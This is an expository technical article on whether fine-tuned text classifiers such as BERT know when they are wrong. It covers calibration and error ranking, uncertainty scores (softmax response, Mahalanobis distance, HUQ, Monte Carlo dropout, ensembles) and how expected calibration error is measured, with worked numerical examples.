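# Do text classifiers know when they are wrong? Measuring calibration and error detection under label noise and distribution shift

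## What a classifier's confidence is, and what it means for it to track errors

A text classifier reads a piece of text and assigns it one label from a fixed list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists catching spam and sorting help-desk tickets by urgency among the everyday decisions that suit a small, fast model. Classifiers built on neural networks usually attach a number between 0 and 1 to each label. People read that number as the chance that the label is right, so they accept labels with high numbers and recheck those with low ones.

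A classifier's confidence can track its errors in two ways. In calibration, the confidence matches how often the classifier is right. In error ranking, the confidence tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A classifier can have either property without the other.

### From a sentence to a confidence

The running example here is the task of deciding whether a sentence is simple or complex to read. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained a classifier for this task on texts graded by the Common European Framework of Reference, the scale from A1 to C2 that language schools use. Texts at B1 or below counted as simple, and texts at C1 or C2 counted as complex. The classifier was a multilingual version of BERT, the language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*.

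Suppose the input is "Ratification remained contingent on parliamentary approval." The program splits the sentence into tokens (words and pieces of words), puts a special marker in front, and passes the sequence through BERT's layers. These produce a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for every token. The vector at the front marker summarizes the sentence. A final layer multiplies it by a table of weights with one row per label to produce one number per label. These numbers, called logits, can take any value, positive or negative, and are not yet probabilities.

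The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For K labels with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of label k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose the logits are 0.4 for "simple" and 1.8 for "complex". Their exponentials are 1.49 and 6.05, which add up to 7.54, so the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.80. A decision rule then picks a label. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) treats the probabilities and the rule as separate building blocks. The most common rule picks the label with the largest probability, so the classifier's answer here is "complex". Its confidence is the probability of that label, 0.80. Under this rule, confidence cannot fall below 0.5 with two labels, or 1/K with K labels.

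With two labels, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 1.4 gives the 0.80 above, a gap of 2.4 gives 0.92, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many high-confidence mistakes to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax, since a small addition to a logit can change the probability a lot. The calculation also doesn't compare the answer with the truth, so 0.80 can be read as a chance of being right only if training has made it one.

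### What training does to the probabilities

BERT's developers pre-trained it on large amounts of unlabelled text, partly by having it fill in hidden words. Fine-tuning then adds the final layer and adjusts all the weights, old and new, to reduce a loss on labelled examples of the task. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is 0.22 at a probability of 0.80 and 0.01 at 0.99, and it reaches zero only at a probability of 1.

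In principle, this loss favours accurate probabilities. If a type of sentence carries the label "complex" 80% of the time, the average loss over that type is lowest, at 0.50, when the model gives "complex" a probability of 0.80. A probability of 0.99 would raise the average loss to 0.93. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the general result that, in expectation, cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the model recovers the true distribution of labels.

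But a training set is finite, and a large network can fit each sentence separately. Each sentence typically has one label, so the loss on it is lowest when the model gives that label probability 1, whatever the proportions of labels among similar sentences. Guo and colleagues explain that once the model classifies nearly all the training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident.

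Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a limiting case: linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can divide without error. No finite set of weights minimises the loss. During training, the direction of the weight vector settles, but its length keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the logits grow with it. Doubling both logits in the example above would raise the confidence from 0.80 to 0.94, and doubling them again would raise it to 0.996, without changing the label. The proof covers only linear classifiers and one restricted kind of deep network, and practitioners often stop training early, so the result indicates which way training pushes a fine-tuned BERT's confidence but not how far. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, describe the same concentration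 of probability on the recorded label in text classifiers, and add that the resulting confidence is typically unwarranted on text from other sources.

### Calibration and error ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right, and the same should hold at every other level. In symbols, with ŷ for the chosen label, y for the correct one and p̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

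P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so its outcome cannot show that 0.8 was the correct confidence. For this reason, Baan and colleagues caution that good calibration on a dataset might not transfer to any individual future prediction.

Error ranking depends only on the order of the scores. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) say that, ideally, the prediction with the higher confidence in any pair should be the one more likely to be right. They call this task failure prediction, while Khallaf and Sharoff call it discrimination and others call it misclassification detection. Because only order matters, the score need not be a probability. It can be any uncertainty score, meaning any number that tends to be higher when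 the prediction is wrong. The simplest is one minus the confidence.

Three invented classifiers show how far apart the two properties can lie. Each labels 1,000 sentences and gets 800 right.

| Classifier | Confidence it gives | Calibrated? | Ranks its errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on every sentence | Yes | Not at all |
| B | 0.99 on the 800 it gets right, 0.98 on the 200 it gets wrong | No | Perfectly |
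| C | 0.95 on 600 sentences (570 right), 0.575 on the other 400 (230 right) | Yes | Partly |

Classifier A could be a program that ignores its input. If 80% of the sentences are simple, it can print "simple, 0.80" every time and be perfectly calibrated. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If every prediction has the same confidence q and the accuracy is a, the calibration error is |a − q|, which is zero when q = a. But A's confidence can't help anyone find its 200 mistakes, because it is the same for every sentence.

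Classifier B has an average confidence of 98.8% but an accuracy of 80%, so a reader who took its confidence at face value would trust every prediction, including the 20% that are wrong. However, the wrong predictions all have a confidence of 0.98, slightly below that of the correct ones, so flagging every prediction below 0.985 would catch all the errors.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a similar pair of models. One always returns the base rate, and the other returns slightly less than 0.5 for negative cases and slightly more for positive ones. The paper calls the two properties "fully orthogonal". Its example concerns separating positive from negative outcomes, whereas error ranking separates right from wrong predictions, but the same reasoning applies.

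Classifier C is closer to what one can hope for, because a classifier that makes mistakes cannot be perfectly calibrated and also give every error a lower confidence than every correct answer. If it separated them this way, no confidence level would contain both, so the accuracy at each level would be either 100% or 0%. Calibration would then require a confidence of 0 on the errors, but the largest softmax probability is always above 0.

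Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. With some labelled examples, an engineer could map B's 0.99 to 1 and its 0.98 to 0, and the new score would give the true chance of being right. No such mapping helps A, because it can only turn one constant into another. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states the general rule that rescaling a single score without changing its order cannot add ranking ability that the model lacks. Corrections that use further information about the input can, in principle, change the ranking.

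### Wrong labels, disputed labels and unfamiliar text

Both definitions require that a correct label exists and is on record, which may not be true. In practice, people also assume that a classifier tested on one collection of text will behave similarly on the next, and this can also be wrong.

Label noise means incorrect labels in the data. In the running example, from *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) needed enough training sentences, so they took articles from Wikipedia and from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children and others who want easy reading, and labelled each sentence by its source. A plain Wikipedia sentence such as "The river is forty kilometres long" would thus be labelled "complex". *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) examines labels supplied by a language model instead of a person, which can also be wrong. Wrong labels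 in the training data distort what the classifier learns. If a test label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error, which distorts the measurement.

Label ambiguity means that competent annotators disagree because the item has no single correct label. For example, if someone sends a company the message "Well, that was quick" after a week's wait, one careful reader will label the emotion as annoyance and another as amusement. Rechecking the annotators' work would remove noise but not this disagreement. Baan and colleagues mention that such disagreement is common for hate speech and emotion, and they note that legitimate variation is difficult to separate from error.

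Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on, such as a new domain, a new language or a new balance of classes. Khallaf and Sharoff's graded training texts were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian. One of their test sets contains sentences from Spanish news articles, so both the language and the kind of text are new. The softmax has no output for text unlike anything in the training data. Its probabilities always add up to 1 over the known labels, so the classifier still labels a sentence in a new language as simple or complex, with some confidence.

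Researchers divide the resulting uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data. The emotion of "Well, that was quick" stays uncertain even if the training set includes many more messages like it. Epistemic uncertainty lies in the model and its limited training, and more or better data can reduce it. A classifier that has never seen Spanish news should have this second kind of uncertainty about it. The boundary between the two depends on what the input includes. Earlier messages in the conversation might show which emotion the customer meant, in which case the uncertainty seemed irreducible only because the input lacked context.

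In a single softmax output, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 can mean that both labels are reasonable or that the model has no basis for choosing. Baan and colleagues find that some researchers read such probabilities as the model's chance of being right, while others read them as the share of annotators who would pick each label. Ordinary fine-tuning produces one fixed mapping from text to probabilities, with no measure of how far to trust that mapping. Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore use other signals, such as how much the answer varies over repeated runs or how far the input lies from the training examples.

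### Who relies on confidence

Confidence is most often used to decide which items need a second look. The user sets a threshold, accepts the predictions above it, and sends the rest to a person. Guo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that hands cases over to a doctor when its confidence is low, and *MedJev* (2026) describes this arrangement for a medical imaging model. A slower and more expensive model can also provide the second look, as in the confidence-based routing that Roitman covers. In all these arrangements, confident mistakes are dangerous because nobody checks them.

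How the user sets the threshold determines which property matters. If a publisher's editor has time to check only 200 of the 1,000 sentences and starts with those that have the lowest confidence, only ranking matters. The editor finds all 200 errors with classifier B, about 85 with C, and about 40 with A, which is no more than a random sample would contain.

Suppose instead that the publisher decides what to check by how much time it would save. A check takes one minute and always finds the error if there is one, while a missed error takes up ten minutes later. Checking saves time on average when the chance of an error exceeds one in ten, so the editor checks every sentence with confidence below 0.9. The editor checks everything from A, which takes 1,000 minutes. The editor checks 400 sentences from C and misses 30 errors, for a total of 700 minutes. The editor checks nothing from B, whose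 confidence never drops below 0.98, and the 200 errors take up 2,000 minutes. A threshold of 0.985 would have cut B's total to 200 minutes, but the publisher could find that threshold only by comparing B's confidence with correct labels.

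## How to get an uncertainty score from a fine-tuned classifier

The uncertainty scores that require the least computation use only the probabilities that a classifier already produces. Others come from comparing the new text with the training texts, running the classifier several times with small random changes, or training several classifiers and comparing their answers.

### Scores from a single set of probabilities

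The simplest score, which researchers call softmax response, is one minus the top probability:

u(x) = 1 − max_k p_k.

The sentence about ratification has label probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, so its uncertainty score is 0.20. The score is highest when the labels are equally probable, so it should pick out texts near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another.

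Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

The same sentence has an entropy of 0.50, using natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum of log K when all K labels are equally likely. For two labels, that maximum is 0.69.

With two labels, softmax response and entropy both depend only on the top probability, so they rank texts in the same order. With three labels, the order can differ. For example, a text with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has a softmax response of 0.40 and an entropy of 0.95, while a text with probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 has a softmax response of 0.45 and an entropy of 0.69. The second text is more uncertain by softmax response because its top probability is lower, but the first is more uncertain by entropy because its probability is more spread out.

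Neither score noticeably increases the compute needed for a prediction. But errors in the probabilities, such as those caused by training that inflates the logits, affect both scores.

### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

Suppose BERT represented each sentence with two coordinates instead of several hundred. The vectors of simple training sentences are centered on (−1, 0) and those of complex ones on (1, 0). Both classes have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. If both are normally distributed and contain equally many sentences, the ideal final layer produces a logit for "complex" that exceeds the logit for "simple" by twice the first coordinate.

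A sentence at (1, 3) has a second coordinate six standard deviations from the centre of either cloud, so almost no training sentences lie near it. The final layer doesn't use the second coordinate, so the logit gap is still 2 and the confidence is still 0.88, the same as for a typical complex sentence at (1, 0). A BERT-base vector has 768 coordinates, but with two labels the logit gap still depends only on the position along one direction.

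Moving in that direction is worse. At (5, 0), four standard deviations beyond the centre of the complex cloud, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved a similar result for neural networks whose hidden units use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the network computes a linear function of its input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a. Each pattern of active units corresponds to one region of the input space. The regions are convex and there are finitely many of them, so an input whose value on one feature keeps growing must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. In that region, every logit changes at a constant rate as the feature grows. If one logit's rate is higher than all the others, the probability of its label approaches 1.

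The proof assumes that, in that final region, every logit changes as the feature grows and no two logits change at the same rate. An input that moves parallel to a decision boundary can violate these conditions. In Ulmer and Cinà's illustrative synthetic two-dimensional data, about 6.3% of the plotted points violated the first condition.

BERT is not such a network. Its attention layers, which mix information between tokens, make the argument much harder (Ulmer, 2024, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*). Text also enters the model as a sequence of token vectors, so there is no single feature to increase without limit. BERT's hidden units use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the 2020 paper left open whether the result extends to it. The theory therefore gives a mechanism for overconfidence on unfamiliar text, but only experiments can show how strongly it affects a fine-tuned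 BERT.

### Distances from the training data

A distance score measures unfamiliarity directly. The most common is the Mahalanobis distance. After fine-tuning, the developer runs every training sentence through the model and keeps its vector from just before the final layer. Averaging the vectors of each class c gives a class centre μ_c, and pooling their spread around the centres gives one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. For a new sentence with vector h, the score is

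u(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

This score is the squared distance to the nearest class centre, with the distance along each direction measured relative to the usual variation in that direction. The calculation for the two-coordinate example follows.

| Sentence | Position | One minus top probability | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | (1, 0.5) | 0.12 | 1 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1 |
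| Unfamiliar | (1, 3) | 0.12 | 36 |

The distance identifies the unfamiliar sentence but does not separate the ambiguous sentence from the clear one. The ambiguous sentence lies halfway between the two classes, among many training sentences, and is close to both centres. The formula keeps only the smaller distance, so the score does not show that the two distances are equal.

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, found that the Mahalanobis score detected errors better than softmax response on one dataset and worse on another. They used ELECTRA, an encoder similar in size to BERT, removed the most uncertain predictions step by step, and added up the errors that remained at each step. On ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic and neutral sentences, the total was 11.8 with the Mahalanobis score and 27.2 with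 softmax response. On Amazon reviews with five levels of sentiment, where neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart, the total was a third higher with the Mahalanobis score, at 4,693 compared with 3,529.

Distance scores have other weaknesses. The method treats each class as a single oval cloud of vectors, with the same shape for every class, which may not fit a class that contains several kinds of text. A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has about 295,000 distinct entries, and estimates from a few thousand sentences are rough. Fine-tuning can also discard the information that makes a text unusual, so its vector ends up close to those of familiar texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues applied spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input, because earlier work found it can improve distance scores.

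Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest are older, general-purpose outlier detectors that don't use the class labels. Khallaf and Sharoff applied them to the same kind of vectors.

Local Outlier Factor compares how crowded the surroundings of a new vector are with how crowded the surroundings of its nearest training vectors are. It first computes a local density, lrd, which is one divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours (with very short distances rounded up, to keep the result stable). The score is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of the new vector:

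LOF(x) = (1/|N(x)|) Σ_{o in N(x)} lrd(o) / lrd(x),

where N(x) is the set of neighbours. If the neighbours are typically 2 units from their own neighbours but the new vector is 6 units from them, the score is (1/2) / (1/6) = 3. A score near 1 means that the sentence fits in. Because the comparison is local, the method can catch a sentence in a gap between two groups that a single class centre would hide. However, an ambiguous sentence in a crowded area also scores about 1, and the result depends on how many neighbours the user chooses.

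Isolation Forest builds many random trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a coordinate and a random cutting point, and splits the training vectors until they are alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. An unusual vector tends to end up alone after only a few cuts. If l̄(x) is the average number of cuts for a new vector and c is the average for an ordinary one, the standard score is

s(x) = 2^(−l̄(x)/c).

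With c = 10, a vector that takes 10 cuts scores 0.50 and one that takes 5 scores 0.71. Since each cut uses a single coordinate, the trees can miss a vector that is unusual only in its combination of coordinates.

The two detectors can give very different results on the same vectors. On the English part of Khallaf and Sharoff's graded texts, Isolation Forest gave a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction 73% of the time. Local Outlier Factor did so 55% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

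### Mixing a distance with a probability

Probabilities can reveal ambiguous texts and distances can reveal unfamiliar ones, so Vazhentsev and colleagues combined them in hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ). Their usual version measures aleatoric uncertainty, U_A, with softmax response and epistemic uncertainty, U_E, with the Mahalanobis score.

The two scores have different scales: softmax response cannot exceed 1, while the Mahalanobis score has no upper limit. HUQ therefore replaces each score by its rank R in a reference dataset D, from least to most uncertain. The central formula is a weighted average of the two ranks:

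U(x) = (1 − α) R(U_E(x), D) + α R(U_A(x), D).

With 1,000 reference sentences spread like the two clouds above, a Mahalanobis score of 1 would rank about 480th and a softmax response of 0.12 about 520th. The ambiguous sentence ranks 1,000th, the highest rank, for softmax response, and the unfamiliar one does for distance. With α = 0.5, the clear sentence gets (480 + 520) / 2 = 500, and both doubtful sentences now score higher, with (480 + 1,000) / 2 = 740 for the ambiguous one and (1,000 + 520) / 2 = 760 for the unfamiliar one.

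The full method applies this average only to texts whose distance exceeds a threshold δ_min. It treats closer texts as familiar and ignores their distance:

- If the text is familiar and its softmax response is above a second threshold, δ_max, the score is the rank of its softmax response in the whole reference dataset.
- If the text is familiar and its softmax response is not above δ_max, the score is the rank among the familiar texts only. There are fewer of these, so the rank is a smaller number.

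A developer has to choose α and both thresholds on labelled data. Vazhentsev and colleagues held back 20% of the training set for this and searched for the values that left the fewest errors. For ELECTRA, the best weight on the softmax rank was 0.4 for ParaDetox and 0.9 for the Amazon reviews, consistent with how well the two scores had performed separately.

HUQ did better than both of the scores it combines on six of eight datasets, with ELECTRA and with BERT. It cannot help when both scores are wrong, and the paper gives examples of correct predictions that got high uncertainty scores on both. The gains also tended to be small where a simple classifier could tell the training vectors from the test vectors, which is a sign of distribution shift. According to the paper, most errors there come from unfamiliar texts, so the distance alone is enough. That doesn't fit the results on the Amazon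 reviews, where the training and test vectors were the easiest to tell apart but the distance did much worse than softmax response.

There is also a flaw in the design. In Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, some of the same researchers point out that a familiar, ambiguous text can outrank one that is both unfamiliar and close to the decision boundary. Ranks from different subsets are also hard to compare. Their revised score, HUQ-2, drops the separate cases:

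U(x) = (1 − α) R_E² (1 − R_A/(cN)) + α R_A² (1 − R_E/(cN)).

Here R_E and R_A are the two ranks, N is the number of validation texts, and c is 1, 2 or 3. Squaring gives extra weight to a text that is extreme in one respect, and the brackets reduce the weight of each rank as the other rises. With c = 1, both brackets are zero for a text that ranks last in both rankings, so the most doubtful text would get the lowest possible score.

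### Several passes with dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at every step, so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. Programs normally turn it off for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same text through the network T times, producing T slightly different sets of probabilities. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) credits Gal and Ghahramani with showing in 2016 that this approximates Bayesian reasoning, which averages over many plausible settings of the weights instead of using just one. The method suits BERT because BERT was already pre-trained with a dropout rate of about 10%.

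Write p_k^(t) for the probability of label k in pass t, and p̄_k for its average over the passes. Four scores are common:

- **Averaged probability:** 1 − max_k p̄_k
- **Variance:** (1/K) Σ_k (1/T) Σ_t (p_k^(t) − p̄_k)²
- **Entropy of the mean:** H(p̄)
- **Mutual information:** H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p^(t))

Mutual information, also called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual passes. The first term represents the total uncertainty and the second represents the uncertainty in the data, so the difference comes from disagreement between the passes.

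Suppose that three passes give "complex" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for one sentence, and 0.6 every time for another.

| | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of "complex" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One minus the top averaged probability | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Variance | 0.06 | 0 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Average entropy of the passes | 0.536 | 0.673 |
| Mutual information | 0.137 | 0 |

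In the left column, the passes differ from the mean by 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The squares of these differences add up to 0.18, and dividing by three gives a variance of 0.06. (The 2025 paper by Vazhentsev and colleagues divides by T − 1 instead, which gives 0.09 but leaves the order of the texts unchanged.) The single-pass entropies are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.611, and their average is 0.536.

Variance and mutual information distinguish the two sentences, but the averaged probability and the entropy of the mean do not. In the right column, the passes consistently give the sentence a borderline score, as one would expect for an ambiguous text. In the left column, the answer depends on which units are off, which suggests that the training data did not determine it. A user who wants to catch every likely error needs the total uncertainty, because ambiguous texts also produce errors. Variance and mutual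 information are better suited to finding texts that the model has not learned to handle.

In practice the separation is less clean. If three passes have logit gaps of −1, 0 and 1, the variance of the probabilities is 0.036. If the gaps are 4, 5 and 6, the logits vary just as much, but the variance of the probabilities is only 0.00004 because the softmax flattens out near 1. Variance therefore tends to be high near the decision boundary and low wherever the classifier is confident, even if the confidence is unjustified. Ulmer also examined individual sentences closely and found that the total uncertainty of several models seemed to be mostly data uncertainty, which leaves little for mutual information to measure.

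Vazhentsev and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Monte Carlo dropout beats softmax response only if dropout is active in all layers. Each pass then has to run the whole network, whereas with dropout only in the final layer, a program could compute BERT's vector once and reuse it.

Results for BERT-like models are mixed. *UAT-LITE* (2026) reports that ten passes improved the calibration of BERT-base on three datasets, but temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, improved it much more. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), dropout helped only with recognizing unfamiliar text. The medical study by Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how well each score ordered predictions for rejection, where 0 means random order and 1 means perfect order. For predicting patient deaths from hospital records, the dropout scores achieved 0.48 to 0.49, compared with 0.38 for softmax response.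 For assigning diagnosis codes, where one record can have several correct labels, the dropout scores were worse than random, at −0.23 to −0.04, compared with 0.25 for softmax response.

### Several models

A deep ensemble replaces the repeated passes with separately trained models. The developer fine-tunes the classifier several times with different random seeds, runs each new text through all the models, and applies the same four formulas to their probabilities. Different seeds lead to different solutions that fit the training data about equally well, so the models should agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. Dropout makes small changes to one solution, and Ulmer and Cinà suggest this difference as one reason the two methods behave differently.

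Ensembles often do well. In the 2023 comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues, an ensemble of five models was the only method that clearly beat softmax response on the Amazon reviews and on a dataset of implicit hate speech. HUQ beat the ensemble on three other datasets while using a fraction of the compute.

To save computation, some researchers train only part of the model several times. *Torch-Uncertainty* used one fine-tuned BERT with three separately trained final classifiers, and even so this version gave the best overall results in its comparison. But the three classifiers receive the same vector from BERT. If the vector for an unfamiliar sentence is close to those for familiar complex sentences, the classifiers will probably all agree on the wrong answer. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tested another design that saves computation,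 which varies the attention layers inside BERT. On a set of film reviews, it matched the three-classifier version in accuracy and calibration and was 2.8% better at recognizing unfamiliar text.

Averaged predictions can still be confident far from the training data. The theorem by Ulmer and Cinà also covers ensembles and dropout in ReLU networks. As one feature grows, the averaged probability, variance, entropy and mutual information all settle at fixed values, which depend on whether the models disagree and no longer on how unusual the input is. If all three models end up certain of "complex", the variance and the mutual information are both zero. If two end up certain of "complex" and one of "simple", the mutual information stays at 0.64, close to its maximum of 0.69.

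### What each score costs and needs

Khallaf and Sharoff split their data into five parts and timed the scores for each part on one graphics processor. Softmax response and entropy took about 1.6 seconds, the Mahalanobis score and HUQ about 5.8, and 20 passes with dropout about 21. All the dropout scores took nearly the same time because they use the same passes and differ only in a little arithmetic at the end. The two outlier detectors took about 1.3 seconds. They cannot really be faster than softmax response, because they need a vector that BERT has to compute first, so the timings probably leave out some of that shared work.

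Distance-based scores can be faster than those figures suggest. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score and HUQ took 3% to 7% longer than softmax response on seven datasets and 19% longer on the eighth. An ensemble of five models took about five times as long as a single model, and training it also requires about five times as much computation.

| Score | Passes per text | Models | Training data needed for the score |
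|---|---|---|---|
| One minus top probability, entropy | 1 | 1 | None |
| Local Outlier Factor, Isolation Forest | 1 | 1 | Texts |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 1 | Texts and labels |
| HUQ | 1 | 1 | Texts and labels, plus labelled validation data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Several, often 10 to 20 | 1 | None |
| Deep ensemble | 1 per model | Several, often 3 to 5 | Texts and labels, to train each model |

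A user who can see only a classifier's probabilities, for example through a web service, can compute only the scores in the top row. A user who has the model but not its training texts can also use dropout. The Mahalanobis score requires the class centres and the covariance matrix, which are computed once from the training texts, so a developer could publish these with the model and keep the texts private.

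## How to measure calibration

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs labelled test data that was not used in training, along with the confidence of each prediction and whether it was correct. Every method pools predictions with similar confidence, either by sorting them into separate groups or by fitting a smooth curve.

### The reliability diagram and the ECE

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test sentences, and the evaluator sorts the predictions by confidence into three groups, called bins.

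| Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence, with one point or bar per bin. A calibrated classifier's points lie close to the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. All three points here lie below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident.

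The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, write it as

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where bin b holds n_b of the N predictions and has accuracy acc(b) and mean confidence conf(b). In the example, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.075.

The signed average gap, also called calibration-in-the-large, is the mean confidence of all predictions minus their accuracy. A positive value means overconfidence, and the calculation needs no bins. Here the signed gap is 0.845 − 0.77 = 0.075, the same as the ECE, because the gap has the same sign in every bin. If the classifier had got 27 of the 30 predictions in the middle bin right instead of 21, that bin's gap would be −0.10, and the signed gap would fall to 0.015 while the ECE stayed at 0.075. The ECE can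 never be smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap.

### How the bins affect the result

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a classifier gives 960 sentences a confidence of 0.96 and gets them all right, and gives 40 sentences 0.95 and gets them all wrong. If one bin covers 0.9 to 1, its mean confidence is 0.9596 and its accuracy is 0.96, so the ECE is 0.0004. If a bin boundary separated the two groups, the ECE would be 0.076. Nixon and colleagues warn that, because of such cancellation, a lower ECE does not always mean better calibration.

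The number of bins affects the ECE even for a calibrated classifier. With a single bin, the ECE is the absolute value of the signed gap, which is close to zero. With one bin per prediction, the gap is 1 minus the confidence for a right answer and the confidence for a wrong one. If the confidences are all near 0.8, the ECE is then about 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The most common version of the ECE uses 15 equal-width bins, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020). But neural networks make most of their predictions with confidence close to 1, so one or two of those bins usually determine the result. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, avoid this problem. When Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, equal-mass bins ranked repair methods more consistently than equal-width bins did.

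More bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer predictions in each, so each bin's accuracy is noisier. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) derives a bound on the total error. This bound is lowest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test items, so eight times as much test data would justify twice as many bins and halve the bound. The result gives only the rate of growth, so it does not determine whether a particular test set needs 10 or 20 bins.

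The number of bins can reverse a comparison between classifiers. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the ECE of copies of an image classifier saved throughout training, using 5 bins and then 2,000. The more accurate copies looked better calibrated with one number of bins and worse with the other.

### Labels other than the predicted one

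The usual ECE uses only the confidence in the chosen label. Suppose a classifier labels 100 sentences complex and 100 simple, always with a confidence of 0.80, and is right about 70 of the "complex" labels and 90 of the "simple" ones. Its overall accuracy is also 0.80, so its ECE is zero. But it is overconfident when it answers "complex" and underconfident when it answers "simple".

Classwise ECE detects this problem. For each label, the evaluator groups all the texts by the predicted probability of that label, compares the probability with how often the label is correct, and then averages the results over labels. In the example, the classifier assigns "complex" a probability of 0.80 for a group of sentences of which 70% are complex, and 0.20 for a group of which 10% are. Both gaps are 0.10, and the gaps for "simple" are the same, so the classwise ECE is 0.10.

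With three or more labels, ordinary ECE also misses errors in the lower-ranked probabilities. If a classifier gives annoyance, amusement and surprise probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the true frequencies of these labels among such messages are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the ECE is zero. This matters to anyone who uses the second most likely label, such as a doctor considering an alternative diagnosis.

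Nixon and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. They evaluated histogram binning, a repair method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar predictions on held-out data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, it cut the ordinary ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but cut the class-conditional version by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Classwise measures, however, include the tiny probabilities that most labels have on most items. With many labels, these can dominate the average unless the evaluator leaves out probabilities below some threshold.

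### Why a calibrated classifier has an ECE above zero

A calibrated classifier gets 80% right on average in a bin of 67 predictions with confidence 0.8, but it may get 75% right in one sample and 84% in another. The ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap between accuracy and confidence, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) call this folding in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. If the true gap is zero and its estimate has standard error σ, the absolute value of the estimate averages σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

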